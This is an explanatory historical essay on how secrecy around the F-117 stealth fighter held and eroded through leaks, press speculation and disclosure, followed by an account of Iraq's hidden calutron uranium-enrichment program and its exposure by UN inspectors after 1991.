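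According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992), DARPA did not invite Lockheed to take part in its stealth research. The company's secret design office, the Skunk Works, had already made two spy planes harder to detect by radar for the CIA, but Lockheed could not tell DARPA about that work until the CIA gave written permission. In 1975 DARPA accepted an unsolicited Lockheed proposal built around Echo 1, a computer program that predicted how a shape would reflect radar. The program could calculate in only two dimensions, so the design consisted entirely of flat panels, and the engineers called it "the Hopeless Diamond". When they showed a model to a visiting officer, the radar detected nothing until a crow landed on the model.

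The Pentagon moved the project to its highest level of secrecy in 1976. Lockheed then built two small test aircraft under the name Have Blue. The first flew in December 1977, and both eventually crashed (Air Force Magazine, *Fade to Black*, 2006). On 16 November 1978, Lockheed received the contract to develop a full-sized combat aircraft, the F-117.

The F-117 first flew on 18 June 1981 and entered service on 26 October 1983, when the Air Force had ten. The Air Force eventually bought 59 and put the program's total cost at $6.56 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990).

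### How the aircraft evades radar

A radar sends out radio waves and detects the echo. An object's *radar cross section* measures how large it appears to the radar. The waves weaken with the square of the distance on the way out, and the echo weakens in the same way coming back, so the signal that returns falls with the fourth power of the distance. This means that

*detection range = k × (radar cross section)^(1/4)*

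where *k* depends on the radar. To cut the range to a tenth, the designers had to make the cross section 10,000 times smaller. Lockheed had cut the cross section of its earlier spy planes by a factor of about 100, but by this formula a radar could still see such a plane at nearly a third of the normal distance.

Most of the improvement came from the shape. The F-117's flat panels are angled to send radar waves off to the side, and a coating absorbs some of what would otherwise return to the radar. Small details could spoil the effect, so Lockheed put screens over the engine intakes to hide the turbine blades and covered the sensor openings with wire mesh fine enough to keep radar out. The exact angles and the frequencies the coating absorbed badly were the facts most worth hiding, because an opponent could have used them to look for weaknesses.

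Some of the theory behind stealth aircraft was published openly in the Soviet Union. In 1962 the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a way to calculate how edges scatter radar waves, and the US Air Force had translated his work by 1971. Richelson (2013), who edited a collection of declassified documents on secret American aircraft, notes that the Soviet air force neither classified the work nor used it.

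### A base in the desert and a cover story for pilots

The Air Force based the F-117s at Tonopah, a largely abandoned Second World War training field about 160 miles north of Las Vegas. It built 54 hangars there and housing for 2,500 military personnel and 1,000 civilians. Cargo planes delivered each F-117 from the factory at night. The pilots flew only at night, and in the early years work often did not begin until an hour after sunset. They slept by day in locked dormitories with blacked-out windows.

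Most of the staff lived near Nellis, a large air base outside Las Vegas. Chartered airliners flew them to Tonopah on Monday and back on Friday, and they could not tell their families where they had been.

Their unit, the 4450th Tactical Group, also flew the A-7, an older attack aircraft. New recruits heard that the group would test electronics for the A-7. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) describes how Major Al Whitley joined in 1980. A colonel in a visitors' room at Nellis asked whether he would like to fly A-7s again, and Whitley had to answer before leaving the room. A superior showed him a photograph of a model F-117 only some months later. Outside the unit, only one person at Nellis, a two-star general, knew its purpose.

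The A-7 was a convincing cover because the unit needed it for training. Its cockpit was similar to the F-117's, and the F-117 had only one seat, so no instructor could join a pilot's first flight. Whitley, the first operational pilot to fly the F-117, was sitting next to his wife in 1988 when she found out about it from the television news.

At Lockheed, the workforce grew from about 75 people to a few thousand. Security checks took months, and employees waiting for clearance worked in a shop called "the icebox", making parts that did not reveal what the aircraft was.

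The Pentagon also kept the secret from American forces and allies. Ben Rich, the head of the Skunk Works, recalls in his memoir *Skunk Works* that when Have Blue flew against a Hawk anti-aircraft missile system, the Marines at the test believed the aircraft's only secret was a black box it carried. The British government learned of the F-117 only in late 1985. Few of the officers who planned joint operations of the American services knew about it, according to *Stealth Technology*, a background paper written for them after the Gulf War.

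American intelligence analysts may not have known what the stealth fighter looked like either. The CIA's Top Secret estimate *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (August 1985) included a figure on the design of stealth aircraft. Richelson points out that the figure came from the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, which had guessed wrong about the fighter's appearance.

### The trade press and the announcement of August 1980

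Cunningham (1991), in *Cracks in the Black Dike*, an article for the Air Force's professional journal, reviewed fifteen years of press reports to see what they had revealed. In the earliest he found, from June 1975, *Defense Daily* reported that the Air Force was developing a small stealth fighter. In August 1976 *Aviation Week* reported that Lockheed had won the contract for a test aircraft. In June 1977 the magazine correctly reported which engines the aircraft would use and that it would first fly later that year.

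In the week of 10 August 1980, the *Washington Post*, ABC News and *Aviation Week* brought the story to the general public. On 22 August the defence secretary, Harold Brown, confirmed at a press conference that stealth technology existed. He said that after so many leaks a denial would not be "appropriate or credible". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* (1980) reported his claim that existing air defences could not intercept the new kind of aircraft. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, spoke of flight tests of several vehicles. Neither man revealed the F-117, which was then almost two years into development.

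A presidential election was less than three months away, and the Republicans were accusing President Carter of neglecting defence. A House subcommittee investigated whether the administration had arranged the leaks. Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of *Armed Forces Journal*, testified that he had held back an article on stealth in 1978 at the Pentagon's request. He said Perry encouraged him in August 1980 to publish a version of it no later than the day before Brown's press conference. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the Navy, testified that Carter had decided to leak the program so he could announce it and take credit. He named David Aaron, a White House aide, as the leaker. Aaron denied this in an affidavit but refused to testify under oath.

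The subcommittee concluded that the announcement was political and had done "serious damage" to national security. It had good reason to suspect the motive, but its case for the damage was much weaker. Cunningham points out that the subcommittee ignored years of articles in the trade press, some of them more detailed than the leaks of 1980. In the spring of 1980, Perry had also increased the number of people in Congress with access to the secret from a handful to more than a hundred, so the secret might not have lasted much longer anyway.

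The Reagan administration then tried to restore the old secrecy. In July 1981 the Air Force secretary, Verne Orr, called the planned stealth bomber a "paper airplane", about five weeks after the stealth fighter had first flown. But reporters kept writing about the fighter, and in March 1982 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was about to go into production.

### A plastic model, missing papers and four crashes

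The 1984–85 edition of *Jane's All the World's Aircraft*, a standard reference book, called the fighter the F-19. The name was wrong, but many people believed it for years, and in 1985 the Testor Corporation released a plastic "F-19" kit. The kit's designer, John Andrews, had used unclassified sources and a thumbnail sketch by a pilot who said he had seen a strange aircraft over the desert. Andrews gave the model smooth curves, but the real aircraft was all flat facets. The only feature he got right was the wedge-shaped tip of the nose, which he knew about from contacts at the company that made it.

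The model kit was a best-seller, especially among Lockheed workers in California, which made it look more credible. It also caused an uproar in Congress. Members passed an assembled model around at a House hearing, and one demanded to know how a model company could reproduce an aircraft that congressmen were not allowed to see. Officials who knew the kit was inaccurate could not say so in public.

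The hearing was about a more serious matter, the loss of records on the stealth fighter. In June 1986 two Lockheed employees had revealed that hundreds of documents, tapes, films and photographs were missing from the company's files. Representative John Dingell said there was evidence that Lockheed had falsified audits to hide the losses. One employee allegedly carried blueprints out in a rolled-up newspaper.

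On 11 July 1986 an F-117 crashed near Bakersfield, California, killing the pilot and starting a brush fire. The Air Force refused to say what had crashed, but it left little doubt by keeping firefighters away from the site and banning low flights within five miles. Searchers spent weeks clearing the area and used explosives to reach buried wreckage. A television crew later found metal fragments there. A book by the aviation writers Bill Sweetman and James Goodall reports that the Air Force had scattered pieces of an old F-101 fighter before leaving, and Cunningham thinks the crew probably found those.

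The next month the *Washington Post* reported the number of stealth fighters and the program's cost, and the *Sacramento Bee* described the base at Tonopah. One of the *Bee*'s witnesses was a civilian who had landed there by mistake in a restored Second World War fighter and been interrogated at length.

Another F-117 crashed in October 1987 but received much less publicity because it came down on military land. Less than a week later, an A-7 hit a hotel in Indianapolis and killed ten people. Journalists found that its pilot belonged to the 4450th, like the pilot killed at Bakersfield, and that the group flew the only A-7Ds left in the active Air Force. This made the A-7, which had helped to hide the program, a clue to its existence.

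An accident in one secret program could also expose another. When a general named Bond died flying a MiG-23, a Soviet fighter the Americans kept at the Area 51 test site in Nevada, his death risked exposing the F-117 and several other secrets, according to a book quoted in Isegoria's *It would be another four years before the public had any idea*.

### Which reports were accurate, and did they do harm?

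Most of the reports that Cunningham examined were partly right.

| Report | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Newsweek*, September 1980 | Stealth aircraft existed | Said that they used electronic jamming; printed a drawing that looked nothing like the F-117 |
| *Wall Street Journal*, March 1982 | Small production run, for surprise attacks on heavily defended targets | Said that an absorbent coating had made a Navy boat undetectable to surface radar |
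| Testor kit, 1985 | Tip of the nose | Almost everything else |
| *Newsweek*, July 1986 | The aircraft that crashed at Bakersfield was a stealth fighter | More than 72 in operation |
| *Washington Post*, August 1986 | Cost of $7 billion; not called the F-19 | About 50 in operation |
| *Indianapolis Star*, November 1987 | A-7s probably kept up the pilots' daytime skills | $150 million per aircraft |

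Cunningham calls the last of these prices grossly inaccurate. The Air Force's figure was $42.6 million, but that leaves out development and the base, among other costs. Dividing the cost of the whole program by 59 aircraft gives about $111 million each, which is not far from the newspaper's figure.

He concluded that none of the reports made the aircraft easier to detect or copy. No accurate picture appeared before November 1988, and nobody published which radar-absorbent materials Lockheed had used or how hot the exhaust was. Even knowing the basic shape would not have helped much. When the Air Force gave drawings of the F-117 to some of its own analysts who knew nothing else about it, they greatly overestimated its radar cross section.

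In Cunningham's view, the most damaging information in the press was the number of aircraft and the warning that the Soviet Union had no adequate defence against them. But when the *Post* reported about fifty aircraft, the true figure was about half that, Air & Space Forces Magazine later wrote, so a Soviet planner who trusted the report would have overestimated the force. Lockheed had been delivering roughly eight a year since 1982, which fits the lower figure much better.

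Cunningham used only unclassified sources, so he could judge what the press had published but not what Soviet spies had obtained. The Air Force thought the Soviet Union would learn almost nothing about countering stealth from a captured aircraft, and Cunningham suspected that the missing Lockheed papers had done more damage than a captured aircraft would.

The F-117's combat record partly supports him. By the 1991 Gulf War its dimensions and detailed photographs were public, yet its crews flew 1,300 missions against Iraq without losing an aircraft. But Iraq had had less than a year to study those details and was much less able than the Soviet Union to use them. NATO lost an F-117 in 1999 during its campaign over Kosovo. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* reports that senior officers privately attributed the loss to limits on how the aircraft could approach and to media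 coverage of take-offs from the base in Italy. If they were right, news of when the aircraft were flying did more harm than years of speculation about how they worked.

### What the Soviet Union knew

Soviet intelligence knew about American stealth research by 1975, within a year of the first studies. According to Westwick, it could read about the research in *Aviation Week* and did not need spies. The CIA's *US Stealth Programs and Technology* (1988) is a ten-page paper on Soviet use of such articles. Soviet writers often cited the reporter Sweetman, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*. In 1986, Sweetman complained in the *Washington Post* that the Pentagon "bluntly refuses to acknowledge that the plane exists at all" (*What You Don't See Is What You Get*).

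Westwick writes that the Soviet Union also had a vigorous espionage program to penetrate American aerospace firms, including those working on stealth. The alleged theft of American radar technology, which Weisskopf (1985) described in *Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S*, gave American officials another reason to worry. The public record does not establish whether Soviet agents ever obtained the F-117's design.

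Knowing about stealth did not give the Soviet Union the technology. CIA analysts were certain that it had no stealth program of its own in the 1970s, but thought that it had probably stepped up its research in the early 1980s because of the Americans' obvious interest (CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984)). This timing gives the House subcommittee's complaint a little support. Soviet officials had been reading about stealth since 1975, but it may have taken an American defence secretary's public endorsement to persuade them to spend more on it.

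The CIA did not entirely mind the leaks, since they mixed truth with fantasy. Published estimates of the radar cross section of the B-2, the stealth bomber that followed, ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre. By the fourth-root formula, a radar would detect an aircraft with the largest estimated cross section at about 47 times the distance of one with the smallest. A Soviet analyst reading American magazines could therefore learn that the bomber existed, but not whether Soviet radars would detect it in time.

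### Why the Air Force ended the secret

By the late 1980s, secrecy was making the aircraft harder to use. The Air Force nearly sent F-117s on the 1986 raid against Libya, but Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal them. Secrecy may also have contributed to the two fatal crashes. Investigators blamed both mainly on spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of which way is up. Flying only at night makes this more likely. The pilots were also tired, partly because the Air Force kept the unit small by giving them jobs that other staff would normally have done.

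Besides hiding the program from the Soviet Union, secrecy let a small Air Force office supervise Lockheed with little interference from Congress or the press, and the aircraft was flying 31 months after the contract. But it also hid problems. The Air Force later told a Senate subcommittee that development costs had grown by 53 per cent, and crashes of test aircraft had delayed the schedule by almost a year.

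In 1988 the Pentagon decided that too much about the F-117 was already public to justify the expense of hiding the rest. The B-2 and a new fighter were also about to come under public scrutiny, which left less reason to spend heavily on concealing an older design. Some Lockheed employees were suing over injuries they said they had suffered while working on the F-117, and the lawsuits might have exposed the program.

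Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon to wait until after the November 1988 election to disclose the aircraft, and officials used the delay to brief allies and consider the effects on arms negotiations. On 10 November, two days after the vote, the Pentagon released one blurry photograph, the correct name, the number of aircraft and a short list of accidents. It did not give the aircraft's size, performance or cost.

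The F-117s were soon flying by day. *Wraps Off, Stealth Joins Day Shift* (1988), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, called the aircraft one of the military's "worst-kept secrets", while Air & Space Forces Magazine has called it one of history's best-kept. The Associated Press was right about the aircraft's existence, but the magazine's view is defensible when applied to the aircraft's appearance, because the photograph astonished most people who had seen the earlier drawings.

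The photograph showed the aircraft at an angle that left its shape unclear, and *Jane's* used it to make a drawing that was far too short. According to Aviation Week's *Unveiling The Stealth Fighter*, the magazine published a long-range picture five months later that revealed the full outline. In April 1990 the Air Force released the aircraft's dimensions and cost, along with film of it. On 21 April it flew two F-117s to Nellis and displayed them to an audience that included pilots' families, who were seeing the aircraft for the first time.

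By December 1989, the Pentagon had started to publicize the F-117. That month, F-117s flew their first combat mission, bombing a field beside a barracks in Panama, although the Panamanian forces had no effective radar for them to evade. TIME's *Bombing Run on Congress* treated the mission as a public relations exercise aimed at the legislators who funded the aircraft.

### Do small test aircraft stay hidden longer?

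The United States has disclosed several other stealth aircraft that never went into production. Northrop's Tacit Blue, a prototype for watching a battlefield by radar, flew 135 times between 1982 and 1985. McDonnell Douglas's Bird of Prey flew 38 times. The Air Force declassified it in 2002 because, according to the official fact sheet, its design techniques had become standard practice.

| Aircraft | Number built | First flight | Officially disclosed | Years hidden |
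|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have Blue | 2 | December 1977 | April 1991 (photographs and technical details) | 13 |
| F-117 | 59 | June 1981 | November 1988 | 7 |
| Tacit Blue | 1 | February 1982 | 1996 | 14 |
| Bird of Prey | 1 | 1996 | 2002 | 6 |

Two of the three test designs stayed classified about twice as long as the F-117, and the third for slightly less time than the F-117. Four aircraft are too few to establish a rule, especially since the Air Force chose all of these dates itself. Any test aircraft it still hides would be missing from the table and could only strengthen the case that small projects stay secret longer.

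The amount that leaked before disclosure is a better test, but those results are also mixed. The trade press reported on Have Blue before it flew. Tacit Blue stayed better hidden. In June 1981 *Aviation Week* mentioned a Northrop stealth aircraft due to fly "soon", which was very probably Tacit Blue, since it flew eight months later. But ten years afterwards Cunningham was still guessing what the report referred to, and thought it might have been the prototype of a rumoured spy plane. Reporters had little more to go on because there was only one aircraft, with no squadron and no crashes on public land.

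Secret aircraft tend to lose this protection once they are used in the field. Sweetman was among the first to spot the RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, and the Air Force acknowledged it in December 2009 after photographs of one in Afghanistan had circulated. Two years later Iran captured one and showed it on television. The public had not heard of the modified stealth helicopters that carried American commandos to Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan on 2 May 2011 until one crashed there. The commandos blew up most of it, but photographs of the surviving tail were in the news within days. On these missions the Pentagon accepted the risk of exposure that Weinberger had rejected in the case of Libya.

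A more recent design followed a pattern closer to the F-117's. In September 2020, an Air Force official revealed that a test aircraft for a new fighter had already flown, but said almost nothing else about it. When the government announced the fighter as the F-47 in March 2025, the Air Force said that experimental versions had been flying for about five years.

### The three dates

The contract of 16 November 1978 was the clearest decision to build the F-117. Soviet intelligence already had grounds for suspicion by then, so the table also shows how long the program stayed secret counting from Lockheed's 1975 proposal.

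It is uncertain when Moscow confirmed that the United States had stealth aircraft, because the evidence would be in Soviet files. The best date for the technology is 22 August 1980, when Brown's announcement gave the American government's own confirmation. Moscow may not have had conclusive proof of the F-117 until the Pentagon published its photograph.

| | Date | Years after the 1975 proposal | Years after the 1978 contract |
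|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | 1975 | less than 1 | none: suspicion came 3 years earlier |
| Confirmation of the technology | 22 August 1980 | about 5 | about 2 |
| Public exposure of the F-117, and the latest date for its confirmation | 10 November 1988 | about 13 | 10 |

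## Iraq's nuclear program before 1991

Iraq spent the 1980s building a secret industry to make material for nuclear weapons, partly on a site that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. Western governments suspected that it wanted a bomb but overlooked its main method of enriching uranium. UN inspectors uncovered that method only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to let them in.

Two of those inspectors, Davis and Kay, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the program was worth $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They took the figures from Kay's testimony to the US Senate in October 1991, only five months after the inspections began. In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), another inspector, Albright, says only that uranium enrichment cost more than $1 billion. The cost is therefore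 very uncertain, though nobody disputes that the program was huge.

### From a bombed reactor to enriched uranium

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, shortly before it was due to start up. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq has always denied this, but its scientists had calculated in 1979 that the reactor could produce up to 2 kg of plutonium a year. Israeli estimates were about four times higher.

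Iraq then compared several ways of enriching uranium, and late in 1981 its leaders decided to pursue enrichment in secret. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who ran the program, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack. He had an obvious interest in blaming Israel, and Iraqi scientists had been studying enrichment before the raid. But the timing partly supports his claim. The bombing blocked one route to a weapon and encouraged Iraq to take another that was much easier to hide.

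### How a calutron works

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same but slightly heavier. Electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS, uses this difference in weight to separate the two. The United States developed EMIS during the Second World War and used it, in machines called calutrons, to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

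A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge, turning them into ions, and a high voltage accelerates the ions into a beam. The beam enters a vacuum tank between the poles of a large magnet, which bends it into a curve:

*radius of curve = √(2 × mass × energy) / (charge × magnetic field)*

All the ions have the same energy and charge, so the heavier ones follow a slightly wider curve. After half a circle the two isotopes land in separate graphite pockets. The distance between the landing points is

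*gap = radius × (difference in mass / mass)*

*The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) gives this distance as 100 cm × 3/238, or about 1.26 cm, for a beam with a radius of one metre.

Ions leave the source at slightly different angles, which blurs the two landing points. In the basic wartime design, the isotopes overlap once the ions stray more than about 6.4 degrees from the centre of the beam. Intense beams spread more, so a machine that handles more uranium separates it less cleanly. A production plant therefore needs many large machines to enrich the uranium to perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, then a second set of smaller machines to bring it above 90 per cent. Workers also have to stop each machine regularly to collect the product and recover the uranium stuck to the walls.

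Iraq planned to install 70 large separators and 20 small ones at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and the same number of each at an identical plant at Ash Sharqat, farther north. Iraq shaped the magnets to focus the beam better than the simplest American machines had, and its engineers called the separators "Baghdadtrons".

### Why nobody expected calutrons

After World War II, the United States stopped using calutrons to make bomb uranium because gaseous diffusion was cheaper. By the mid-1950s it had declassified nearly all the technical details of the calutron. American officials assumed that no country would choose such an inefficient method, and in 1983 a standard book on enrichment called the calutron "no longer a viable process".

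Efficiency mattered much less to a government that wanted a few bombs and had cheap electricity. Iraq often did not use much of the power its dams could generate. The Iraqi review of 1981 also noted that calutrons had no fast-moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers, and that one broken machine would not stop the others. Computers and fibre optics, which the wartime designers did not have, made the machines easier to control. Davis and Kay think Western experts underestimated calutrons partly because they ignored these improvements.

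The main equipment was not on export control lists either. Ordinary research laboratories used the same vacuum pumps, electronics and machine tools. The iron cores for the magnets were harder to explain, so the Iraqi State Electric Establishment ordered them from a European foundry in a rough shape that would not attract suspicion. Iraqi factories then machined them to their final form. A finished magnet was about 5.5 metres across and weighed more than 50 tons. The foundry later gave the IAEA its drawing of the order. Davis and Kay ask whether intelligence agencies should have noticed how much of this ordinary equipment Iraq was buying, though its purpose is clearer in hindsight.

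Iraq also worked on gas centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning a uranium gas very fast. Many of the parts and materials were under export control, but Iraq got them with extensive help from German experts between 1988 and 1990. It imported enough aluminium tubing for 2,500 centrifuge casings, and some of its machine tools came with special fittings for making centrifuges. Export controls therefore do not fully explain the difference between the centrifuge and calutron programs. Another factor was that hardly anyone was looking for calutrons, while foreign governments were looking for centrifuges.

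### Hiding the program from inspectors

The IAEA's bulletin reported that two inspectors visited Tuwaitha in November 1981 and found no evidence that Iraq was breaking its agreement. They counted 39 French fuel assemblies, containing about 12.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. At about the same time, Iraq's leaders were deciding to enrich uranium secretly.

Over the following years, Iraq built several generations of calutrons at Tuwaitha. The inspectors continued to visit two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Iraq could largely control what the inspectors saw by choosing what to declare.

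Iraq even misused a reactor that the IAEA was inspecting. From 1988 Iraqi technicians put uranium into a model fuel bundle, meant only for display, and irradiated it in the Soviet-built reactor to make plutonium. They extracted more plutonium from fuel that the IAEA had exempted from inspection. Inspectors reported totals of five or six grams, less than a thousandth of what the agency considers enough for a bomb, but the work was still a clear violation.

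Inspectors had no reason to visit Tarmiya, so it needed different protection. A Yugoslav company built it to Iraqi specifications, and Iraqi crews then used the same plans to build Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya had no air defences or rings of fences, which would have made it look important from above, but the whole surrounding area was closed to civilians. An underground cable supplied its electricity. Large air filters in the chemical buildings would have kept uranium dust from escaping.

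The program also disguised its paperwork. The group designing the bomb was called Petrochemical-3, or PC-3. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons* (Albright and O'Neill, 1999) describes how Iraqi officials searched scientific databases for technical information, possible suppliers, and help in inventing believable cover stories.

### What Western agencies knew, and what the bombing missed

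Before the war, intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium. Erkman and colleagues quote a 1992 article by Albright and the journalist Mark Hibbs, which concluded that the agencies had concentrated on centrifuges and "missed the calutron effort completely". A year later, Albright added that the agencies had known enough before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 to justify some kind of intervention. Jon Jennekens, a former head of IAEA inspections, complained that nobody told the IAEA's secretariat that American and British agents had caught Iraqis trying to buy high-precision timing devices.

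Politics may have made governments less curious about Iraq. The United States leaned towards Iraq during its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Davis and Kay suspect that anger at Israel over its raid on the Osirak reactor made the IAEA more sympathetic to Iraq.

When the air war began in January 1991, President George H. W. Bush said it would destroy Saddam Hussein's "nuclear bomb potential". Pilots hit every important building at Tuwaitha. American analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An aircraft diverted from another mission made the first attack on its largest building, firing a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. Commanders ordered heavy raids on Tarmiya and the matching buildings at Ash Sharqat only after seeing this.

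The bombing wrecked buildings, but Iraqi crews saved much of what was in them. They buried calutron parts in the desert and moved the irradiated reactor fuel from Tuwaitha to pits in farmland during the raids. They also kept the program's records. Iraq had planned to develop and make the weapons themselves at Al Atheer, and enough of that site survived the bombing that inspectors had it demolished in the spring of 1992.

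### The first inspections and the truck convoy

The ceasefire required Iraq to declare its nuclear facilities and allow inspectors to go anywhere. Its declaration of 27 April 1991 left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and Al Atheer, among other sites. When the first IAEA team arrived in mid-May, Iraqi staff showed it where they had buried the reactor fuel and helped measure it. Thorne writes that the early signs "looked good". But elsewhere at Tuwaitha, inspectors found stripped buildings, traces of burned records, and rubble spread after the bombing to hide earlier activity.

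At Tarmiya, the team noticed rows of identical electrical cabinets and a power supply much too large for a site that supposedly made transformers. Together, the two buildings flanking the main one held 132 one-megawatt transformers. This evidence ruled out a centrifuge plant or missile factory, but the inspectors did not immediately know what the site was.

Several kinds of evidence then emerged within a few weeks. A defector who left Iraq during the first inspection said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge EMIS project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets, near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had gone. Veterans of the American wartime calutron program helped interpret the buildings at Tarmiya from the team's photographs. The defector supplied the idea of EMIS, but his account would have been much weaker without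 the photographs of the discs.

The second team, led by Kay, set out to find the magnets. On 23 June, Iraqi guards kept the team out of a military camp at Abu Ghraib, where the inspectors could see boxes through the fence and hear heavy machinery starting up. When the guards let the inspectors in three days later, the place was empty.

On 28 June the team arrived without warning at another camp, near Falluja. Guards again refused to let it in but allowed some of the inspectors to climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres around the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Some of the magnets on the trucks were not fully covered. Iraqi security men fired shots and searched the photographers, but they kept the film. When the UN demanded to see the trucks, Iraq assembled a different convoy and let the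 inspectors spend two days examining it.

On 7 July, under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq admitted to enriching uranium with calutrons and working on centrifuges, chemical enrichment and plutonium. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA.

### What the samples showed

Later accounts often credit dust samples with exposing the calutrons. *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002) reports that analysts found uranium so depleted in uranium-235 that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it, and that further inspections and analyses "led to Iraq's disclosure". The newspaper Dawn dates the first traces of enrichment to the May 1991 inspection.

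The chemist David Donohue, who wrote the 2002 account, had described the events differently ten years earlier. In *Dans les coulisses*, he and Zeisler describe testing calutron parts that inspectors collected on their third visit, after Iraq had confessed. The graphite pockets held uranium ranging from 0.06 per cent uranium-235, far below the natural level, to almost 7 per cent. The results agreed with Iraq's declaration. Samples from May may have strengthened the suspicion, but in their accounts from 1991 and 1992, the inspectors attribute Iraq's confession mainly to the convoy photographs and the pressure that followed.

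The laboratory also dated Iraq's plutonium, which inspectors could not have done by looking at equipment. Purified plutonium slowly produces another element, americium. By measuring how much americium had built up, analysts estimated that Iraq had separated the plutonium between October 1988 and December 1990.

### The documents seized in Baghdad

Through the summer of 1991, Iraq insisted that none of this work was for weapons. PC-3 had been moving its files since the inspections began, and the sites that inspectors visited contained almost no documents. In September, intelligence sources directed a team of 45 inspectors under Kay to two buildings in central Baghdad. The second was next to the headquarters of Iraq's internal security service and across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months.

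On 23 September the team found reports on the design of an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of uranium until it sets off a chain reaction. Iraqi officials seized most of the documents, held them for about six hours, and later said they had used the time to remove all the papers of PC-3's weapons group. But the inspectors had kept some documents. According to IAEA reports collected in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, these proved that Al Atheer was meant to develop and produce nuclear weapons.

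The next day the inspectors found personnel and purchasing records and hid some of them in their clothes. Iraqi guards then detained the team in a car park until 28 September. Team members read documents to headquarters by telephone while television crews filmed the standoff. Both sides finally agreed to copy the papers, and about 70,000 pages went to Vienna.

Iraq admitted on 14 October that it had done research on nuclear weapons, and a week later that it had built Al Atheer partly for them. But it continued to hide its suppliers. The IAEA's report (1991) on the November inspection describes Iraq's persistent efforts to conceal purchases and its vague answers about bomb design.

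### How close was Iraq to a bomb?

Iraq had made very little enriched uranium. Eight separators were operating at Tarmiya when the bombing started. Iraq declared that it had produced about 600 grams in total, with an average enrichment of 4 per cent. It had produced less than a gram of uranium enriched above 10 per cent.

Estimates of how soon it could have had a bomb nevertheless range from a few months to several years.

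| What Iraq would have had | Estimated time | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Enough calutron uranium for one bomb (Davis and Kay) | 18–30 months | Tarmiya develops largely as planned |
| First 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium from Tarmiya (Albright) | 1992 at the earliest | Plant works well and starts with slightly enriched uranium |
| The same amount (Albright) | 1993 or later | Plant uses natural uranium |
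| One nuclear device made with reactor fuel (Albright) | Mid-1991 to end of 1991 | Iraq solves its remaining technical problems |

The first three estimates are close if the 18 to 30 months began in January 1991. They also look optimistic about Iraq's progress. Workers had been installing about one separator a month since January 1990, and at that pace they would have finished all 70 in late 1995. In one of the working machines, the ion sources ran at about two-thirds of the planned current, for 15 to 25 per cent of the time instead of 55 per cent. If all eight had done as well, they would have made only about 0.3 to 1 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, even with a working second stage, compared with the 15–30 kg that Davis and Kay give for the finished plant. Iraq had never tested its second-stage machines. It tried to buy slightly enriched uranium abroad, which would have sped up production,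 but inspectors concluded that the attempt had failed.

The last estimate concerns a different plan. Shortly after invading Kuwait, Iraq ordered its scientists to take the highly enriched uranium out of its inspected reactor fuel and build a bomb within six months. This would have avoided most of the problems at Tarmiya. Six months was also about the usual interval between IAEA visits, so inspectors might have discovered the missing uranium too late. By January 1991 the work was several months behind, and a warhead small enough for a missile would have taken much longer. The inspectors learned of this plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who oversaw it, defected, so it could not have influenced the early estimates.

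If the emergency plan had worked, Iraq would probably have had a crude device in less than a year. It was probably at least a couple of years from producing its own uranium for a bomb. The IAEA ultimately found no indication that Iraq had succeeded in making a weapon, according to the Acronym Institute's summary.

### Did a visitor to CERN give the secret away in 1979?

Andre Gsponer, a physicist who worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, believes the calutron program could have been exposed before it properly began. In the spring of 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited Gsponer's colleague Klaus Freudenreich and asked detailed questions about an unusual magnet. The engineer said Jafar, Freudenreich's former colleague, had sent him. The engineer claimed to be interested in storing energy, but energy storage would have required a superconducting magnet, and this one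 was conventional. Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted to build calutrons.

CERN's director general and Jack Steinberger, a senior physicist there, rejected the story when a Geneva newspaper published it in 1995. Steinberger said that the magnet's design had no conceivable use in calutrons. The director general pointed out that Iraq had chosen a different design and that the engineer had received only public information. But Khidhir Hamza, a former official in the Iraqi program, later said that Iraq had obtained magnet-design software from CERN in the 1970s for EMIS. That makes Gsponer's guess about the visit quite plausible, although Iraq did not choose calutrons as its main method until late 1981.

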